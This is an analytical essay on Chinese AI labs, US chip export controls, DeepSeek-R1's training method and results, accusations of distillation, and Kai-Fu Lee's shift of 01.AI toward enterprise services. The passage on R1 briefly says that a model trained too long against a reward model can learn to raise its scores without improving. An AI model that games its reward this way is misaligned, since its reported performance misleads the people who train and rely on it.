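If a lab with computing power C and efficiency m scores a + b log(mC), the gap between two labs is b log(m₁C₁/m₂C₂). When both use the same methods, the gap depends only on the ratio of their computing power. A lab with 2,000 GPUs would have to be 50 times as efficient as a rival with 100,000 to match it, and would have to keep the rival from learning how, but 01.AI and DeepSeek both published their methods.

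This argument is sound, but it implies too long a lag. If training efficiency improves fourfold a year, as Amodei estimates, a lab with a fiftieth of the computing power should be almost three years behind. The best models of late 2024 didn't yet use 100,000 GPUs, but even the smaller gap in computing power between Yi-Lightning and GPT-4o would mean a lag of at least a year. Chinese models actually trailed by about seven months on average. One likely reason is that a follower needs less computing power, since it knows which ideas work and can train on the leader's answers.

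How much cheaper training matters for export controls depends on their purpose. Hampton (2025), in *Can China Build Advanced AI Without Advanced Chips?*, distinguishes keeping China behind the United States from keeping its AI below some dangerous level of ability. Efficiency gains that both countries share don't help China overtake the United States, but they will eventually get its AI past any fixed level.

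A chip shortage also makes new methods harder to find, because researchers need chips to test them. Hampton describes a Chinese lab that was working on techniques similar to those in Sora, OpenAI's video generator, but lacked the computing power to make videos longer than a few seconds. Lee said in November 2026 that American companies had good reasons to spend more, including giving top researchers enough computing power to experiment.

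DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was blunter than Lee about the shortage. He said in 2024 that money had never been DeepSeek's problem, and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Liang had an interest in seeing the bans end, but he also ran one of the most efficient labs in China and did not claim that efficiency had solved the shortage, whereas Lee was telling people that chips would not be a problem.

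Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls limit Chinese computing power, but points out that they didn't stop DeepSeek from releasing a strong, cheap model. Lin and Heim argue that DeepSeek's success was not a fair test of the controls. The company had bought 10,000 A100s before the controls, and it trained V3 on H800s, which the first version of the rules allowed and which Lin and Heim consider a match for the H100. They argue that if the government had restricted the H800 sooner, DeepSeek would have had to use H20s, which have less than a sixth of the computing performance.

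By mid-2025 the controls had badly hurt Chinese chipmaking, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025). The US commerce secretary expected Huawei, China's main AI chip company, to make only 200,000 AI chips that year, while China had legally imported about a million weakened Nvidia chips the year before. That is a problem for Kumar's argument, at least up to then. But the quality of Chinese models had hardly suffered.

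The effect on running those models was less clear. DeepSeek had to restrict access to its service after R1 came out, presumably because it couldn't meet demand. Wang Qi, a senior executive at Tencent Cloud, suggested that chip shortages could slow adoption or make it more expensive. But media reports claimed that up to 80% of China's AI chips might be unused, many of them in badly run data centres.

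### The restrictions of November 2026

Chinese companies could also get around the controls by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for overseas data centres that give Chinese companies large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips. Citing anonymous sources, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

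Doubling the time between Moonshot's releases would be a substantial setback. If each new model arrived as far behind the Americans as before, Moonshot's average lag would grow by three months and its lag just before a release would grow by six.

OpenAI and Anthropic have made distillation harder. Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai, had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. One of the newspaper's sources said that better safeguards against distillation had partly caused the delay, and that the new chip rule could push the release into 2027. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* also describes the government and the American labs as cracking down at the same time.

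These reports support Amodei and RAND on the main point. If efficiency had made up for the missing chips, losing rented chips would not threaten to double Moonshot's schedule. The reports also suggest that some of the low cost of Chinese models came from using American ones, which a cost figure for the final training run can't show. But the rule was a week old when the reports appeared, and its effects were still forecasts. The delay that had already happened had more to do with distillation than with chips.

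Z.ai released GLM-5.4 on 23 November. It builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and the company says a new design lets it match models three or four times that size. If that is true, it is the kind of saving under pressure that Lee described in 2024, although Z.ai had been planning to release the bigger model.

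## DeepSeek, open models and who profits from them

In January 2025, a few weeks after V3, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that did about as well as OpenAI's o1 in mathematics. Under its MIT licence, anyone could download, modify and sell it. Users could also read R1's reasoning, whereas OpenAI had kept o1's hidden. By March, Lee was rebuilding his company's business around DeepSeek.

### How R1 learned to reason

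In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) began with a trial model called R1-Zero. They took V3 as it stood after pretraining and gave it problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a known result and coding tasks with tests. They left out mathematical proofs because proofs are hard to verify.

The model wrote 16 answers to each problem. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, with a separate reward for following the required layout. Nobody graded the reasoning itself. The training algorithm then compared each answer with the other 15:

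advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Leaving aside the layout reward, if four of the 16 answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem. The usual algorithm needs a second model, often about as large as the first, to predict the reward. DeepSeek's method compares the answers with each other instead, so it doesn't need the second model.

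R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a contest for American high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Its answers became longer and more often included checks of earlier steps, although the researchers had given it no worked examples to imitate.

R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes switched between Chinese and English in the middle of an argument. For R1, the researchers started with thousands of readable worked examples, added a reward for keeping to one language, and later included tasks such as writing. No program can check an essay, so another model scored those answers. The researchers used these scores only for the last 400 training steps, because with longer training a model can learn to get higher scores without improving.

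| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | OpenAI o1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 39.2% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| Contest programming (Codeforces rating) | 1134 | 2029 | 2061 |
| Fixing real software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 42.0% | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| Editing code in several languages (Aider-Polyglot) | 49.6% | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| Difficult science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 59.1% | 71.5% | 75.7% |
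| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 24.9% | 30.1% | 47.0% |

R1 was level with o1 in mathematics and contest programming, where a program can check the answers, but well behind in recalling facts. DeepSeek used OpenAI's own scores for o1 because it had trouble getting access to the model from mainland China.

The extra training cost only $294,000 (147,000 GPU-hours at $2 an hour), on top of V3's $5.6 million. The $294,000 excludes the experiments DeepSeek ran on a smaller model beforehand.

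### Lee's "DeepSeek moment"

In June 2024 Lee said China was still waiting for its ChatGPT moment. At a Beijing forum in late March 2025 he said it had arrived, and called it China's "DeepSeek moment" (Liang and Li, *China hits its 'ChatGPT moment' with DeepSeek, says 01.AI CEO Kai-Fu Lee*). He praised DeepSeek for reverse-engineering how to train a reasoning model and then publishing the method. He also told Reuters that China had pulled ahead in infrastructure software engineering, the work of getting the most out of large numbers of chips.

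He was right that DeepSeek had published its method. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the paper before *Nature* published it that September, said in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand". The team added details to the first version in response to reviewers' comments, including the kinds of training data it had used, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

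The paper can't show whether DeepSeek reverse-engineered OpenAI's method, because OpenAI hasn't published how it trained o1. DeepSeek may have found the same method or a different one that works about as well. Lee was more careful with Reuters, allowing that DeepSeek might only be catching up.

The paper is weaker evidence for a Chinese lead in infrastructure. Guo and colleagues describe how they checked answers while the GPUs did other work, moved idle models out of GPU memory, and packed texts of different lengths together to waste less computing. This is good engineering, but they don't compare it with OpenAI's or Google's systems, which are private. They also relied partly on vLLM, open-source software that began at the University of California, Berkeley. Lee may have been right that China led in infrastructure, but R1 alone isn't enough evidence to establish it.

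### Did DeepSeek learn from OpenAI's models?

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of taking a shortcut by distillation, training its model on the outputs of OpenAI's models. If that is true, Lee's account of Chinese ingenuity needs qualifying, because some of R1's abilities came from work that OpenAI paid for.

Guo and colleagues partly concede the point. They say they pretrained V3 on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add text written by other models. But some of those pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from those models indirectly. That matters for R1 too, because reinforcement learning works only if the model sometimes gets the right answer, and V3 got that ability from pretraining.

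R1's reasoning is harder to explain this way. V3's pretraining text ended in July 2024, two months before OpenAI released o1, and o1 hid its full reasoning from users anyway. DeepSeek says R1's worked examples came from R1-Zero, with some editing by people and by V3.

Lee replies that everyone learns from everyone. In a Chinese interview published by NetEase, he said that all the American companies had studied DeepSeek when its model came out. A commentary in Fortune (2026) mentions a similar argument from David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar", and the investor David Friedberg, who said that even Google had distilled Yahoo while developing its search engine.

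These replies show that copying is common, but they don't show how far Chinese labs would have got without it. Studying a paper that a rival chose to publish is also different from training on a rival's answers without permission. Lee knew why American labs objected. In January 2025 he said that Anthropic was keeping its largest new model, Opus, to itself, partly because competitors would buy access and train their own models on its answers.

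### How 01.AI stopped building its own models

At the launch of Yi-Lightning in October 2024, Lee denied rumours that leading Chinese start-ups were giving up pretraining. He said 01.AI "will never abandon pre-training", though the company had already begun to retreat from it.

| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| May–June 2024 | 01.AI drops its plan for Yi-X-Large, a model bigger than its flagship Yi-Large |
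| October 2024 | Lee says that 01.AI will never abandon pretraining |
| December 2024 | 01.AI tells its pretraining and infrastructure teams that they are being reassigned; many staff move to Alibaba |
| Early January 2025 | Lee announces a joint lab with Alibaba and says that 01.AI will still pretrain, but nothing larger than Yi-Lightning |
| Later in January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 |
| March 2025 | 01.AI launches Wanzhi, software that helps companies use DeepSeek and other models |
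| September 2026 | 01.AI's public platform stops offering model trials and paid access |

Lee himself gave the 2024 dates in Wallstreetcn's *In conversation with Kai-Fu Lee* (2025) and KrASIA's *Kai-Fu Lee sets the record straight on 01.AI's pivot*. His October promise was narrowly accurate, since 01.AI had just pretrained Yi-Lightning, but he didn't mention that he had cancelled the larger model four months earlier.

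Lee had left the race for the biggest models before R1 came out, so Stanciuc (2026), in *Kai-Fu Lee stopped building AI models and started selling enterprise data infrastructure*, is only partly right that he conceded the model race after DeepSeek. R1 probably ended what remained of his effort to compete on models. That January he had told Wallstreetcn's interviewer that no company should cling to pretraining once the models it produced were no better than open-source ones, and that Yi-Lightning was still better. In March he told Reuters that it had become "courageous" for a start-up to invest in proprietary models.

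Lee's most convincing reason was money. He estimated that 5,000 to 10,000 GPUs would cost $200–300 million a year, while 01.AI's revenue in 2024 was about $15 million. He was less consistent about the scaling law. He told one interviewer that it had taken only a year to go from believing in it to doubting it, but told KrASIA the same week that the decision had nothing to do with doubts about scaling.

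Lee also generalized from his company's situation, saying that only giant companies could afford to train the largest models. *彭博社对话李开复*, 01.AI's account of a March 2025 Bloomberg interview, reports his prediction that the Chinese field would shrink to DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. So far he looks wrong. Moonshot, a start-up founded in the same month as 01.AI, built Kimi K3 with 2.8 trillion parameters, more than four times as many as DeepSeek's V3. K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is the largest open-weight model in the world, according to People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026).

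TechNode's *Kai-Fu Lee's 01.AI secures Hangzhou state investment* (2026) reports that 01.AI now customizes DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Zhipu's GLM for business customers, and earns about half its revenue outside China. The company has relied on other companies' work from the start. In November 2023, developers noticed that its Yi-34B model used the architecture of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, with two components renamed. 01.AI agreed to restore the names. It had trained Yi-34B's parameters itself, whereas it now starts from parameters trained by its former rivals.

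01.AI's new business seems to be growing. *对话李开复* (宋, 2026) reports that the company took orders worth about 500 million yuan (roughly $70 million) in 2025 and had 1.5 billion yuan in contracts for 2026 by June. Lee now models 01.AI on Palantir, the American company that sells data and decision software to governments and large businesses.

### Android and the iPhone

After R1, Lee briefly thought open models would win outright. "The closed-source route is unsustainable," he said at the Beijing forum in March 2025. Seven months later, at TED AI, he said he didn't think open-source models would win. He expected more apps and engineers to use open models, which people can inspect, adapt and keep for free, but thought more of the money would still go to closed ones.

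In a 2026 Capgemini interview, *Open vs. closed AI models*, Lee compared AI to smartphones. Apple may make more profit from the iPhone than all the Android manufacturers combined, but far more people use Android. Lee expects closed American models to be too expensive for many customers in China, India and other emerging markets, so he thinks Chinese open models will reach more people while American companies earn more.

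Lee also advises countries that can't afford to train a frontier model to take an open model, which he compares to a frozen pizza, and keep training it on their own language, laws and values. This would cost a few million dollars instead of a few hundred million. The advice may be good, but what he recommends is close to what 01.AI sells.

The smartphone comparison leaves out how Google makes money from Android. Google gives Android away and earns from the searches and app sales on it. A lab that gives away its model earns nothing when another company runs it, so the lab needs enough customers to pay for its own service. Much of the profit from open models could therefore go to cloud providers, or to companies like 01.AI that adapt the models.

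For closed labs, the problem is that switching models can be much easier than switching phones. Lee says they will make money the way Microsoft did with Windows, by getting businesses to build on their products and using the revenue to improve them. He cites Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, as an example.

The argument also depends on Chinese models staying much cheaper, and the advantage Lee claims has shrunk. In March 2025 he said that R1 was five to ten times as cost-efficient as comparable American models, and he told Capgemini that Chinese models can cost a sixth to a tenth as much. IT之家's *李开复：中国开源大模型让美国人很担忧* (2026) reports that in August 2026 he called Kimi K3 perhaps 60% cheaper than American products, which makes the American price only two and a half times as high. A month later he told Bloomberg that Chinese models cost a third as much. These comparisons involve different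 models, and K3 is unusually large, so the gap may not be closing everywhere. But they suggest that a Chinese lab loses some of its price advantage when it builds a model close to the frontier.

Even a smaller discount can worry American companies. Lee said in August that more of them were adopting Chinese open models, and that people were openly discussing whether the closed American system might collapse. IT之家 also reports that Dean W. Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, complained that open-weight models hold back further investment in AI. If customers can get a nearly equivalent model for much less money, investors have less reason to fund the next expensive one.

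International Business Times' *Chinese AI Models Are Winning Users With Lower Prices* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic make ten times as much revenue as their Chinese competitors. So far, this fits Lee's expectation about who would make the money and supports his comparison, but revenue isn't profit. Apple earns far more than it spends on the iPhone, while the American labs are still raising enormous sums from investors.

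### Consumer apps and business software

At TED AI, Lee said he expected the United States to lead in business software because Chinese companies aren't in the habit of paying for software subscriptions. He didn't expect anything to replace that business model soon.

The revenue gap and Lee's own experience both fit his forecast for business software. In June 2026 he listed the changes needed before the Chinese market would take off, including customers paying for results instead of choosing the lowest bid. 宋 notes that not all of these changes had happened. Lee's company was still looking abroad for half its business.

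His forecast that China would at least draw level in consumer AI is harder to judge. In January 2025 Lee told Wallstreetcn that he had expected since the previous May that AI apps would take off in 2025, and he predicted a "massive explosion" of consumer apps that year. His reason, given at TED AI, was that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent are better than Meta or YouTube at working out what users want, and will move faster. But the new users of Chinese models include software developers and businesses attracted by low prices, so the models' growth in users doesn't show that Chinese consumer apps are ahead. The boom also didn't help 01.AI much because, as Lee said himself, the giants control the users.

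Lee has also revived his 2018 argument that China has an advantage in data. He accepts that China lost this advantage when labs began training language models on the public internet, where English text is especially plentiful and good. He told Capgemini that China is regaining it because people are recording more of their lives with new devices and Chinese people object less to being recorded. He records all his company's meetings and has a language model analyse them. No one yet knows whether such recordings will improve the best models.

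### Profit, competition and the state

In November 2026 Lee told *Fortune* that Chinese AI companies are "born to make money", not to win a race to artificial general intelligence. He also denied that they release open models as part of a government plan. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, he said that competition had driven the move to open models, citing DeepSeek, and that venture investors fund Chinese companies just as they fund American ones.

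The remark about money is too sweeping. Lee said in January 2025 that 01.AI had itself started out pursuing artificial general intelligence, that this goal had helped it attract talented staff, and that many of them still dreamed of achieving it. DeepSeek is also a poor example of a company serving venture investors, because its founder's hedge fund paid for its work up to R1.

His commercial explanation for openness is stronger. He told Capgemini that Chinese companies share their models because they can't win with closed ones. They behave like a study group, each building on what the others publish. A company with less money and computing power than OpenAI has reason to do this without any instruction from Beijing. Sharing models also attracts users who would hesitate to depend on a Chinese company's servers.

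But the state is more involved than Lee's comparison with American venture capital suggests. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that investors with government ties took part in more than 140 Chinese AI deals in 2025. 01.AI made such a deal on 28 October 2026, about two weeks before the *Fortune* interview appeared. TechNode reports that state-backed investors in Hangzhou and its Linping district agreed to invest hundreds of millions of yuan, and that 01.AI will set up its headquarters in Linping. Lee also told Capgemini that the government's priority of using AI in factories creates demand and aligns funding with it.

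None of this proves that officials told companies to publish their models. A government can invest in a company for many reasons, and the praise for open models in People's Daily Online, the Communist Party newspaper's website, came nearly two years after R1 had shown their appeal. The evidence fits companies choosing openness for commercial reasons and the state supporting an industry that already served its aims.

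The two would be easier to separate if Beijing restricted exports of China's best models. Companies would then have to give up foreign users to satisfy the government, and 01.AI could lose access to new models for the half of its business that is abroad. As of late November 2026, Moonshot was still able to publish the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.
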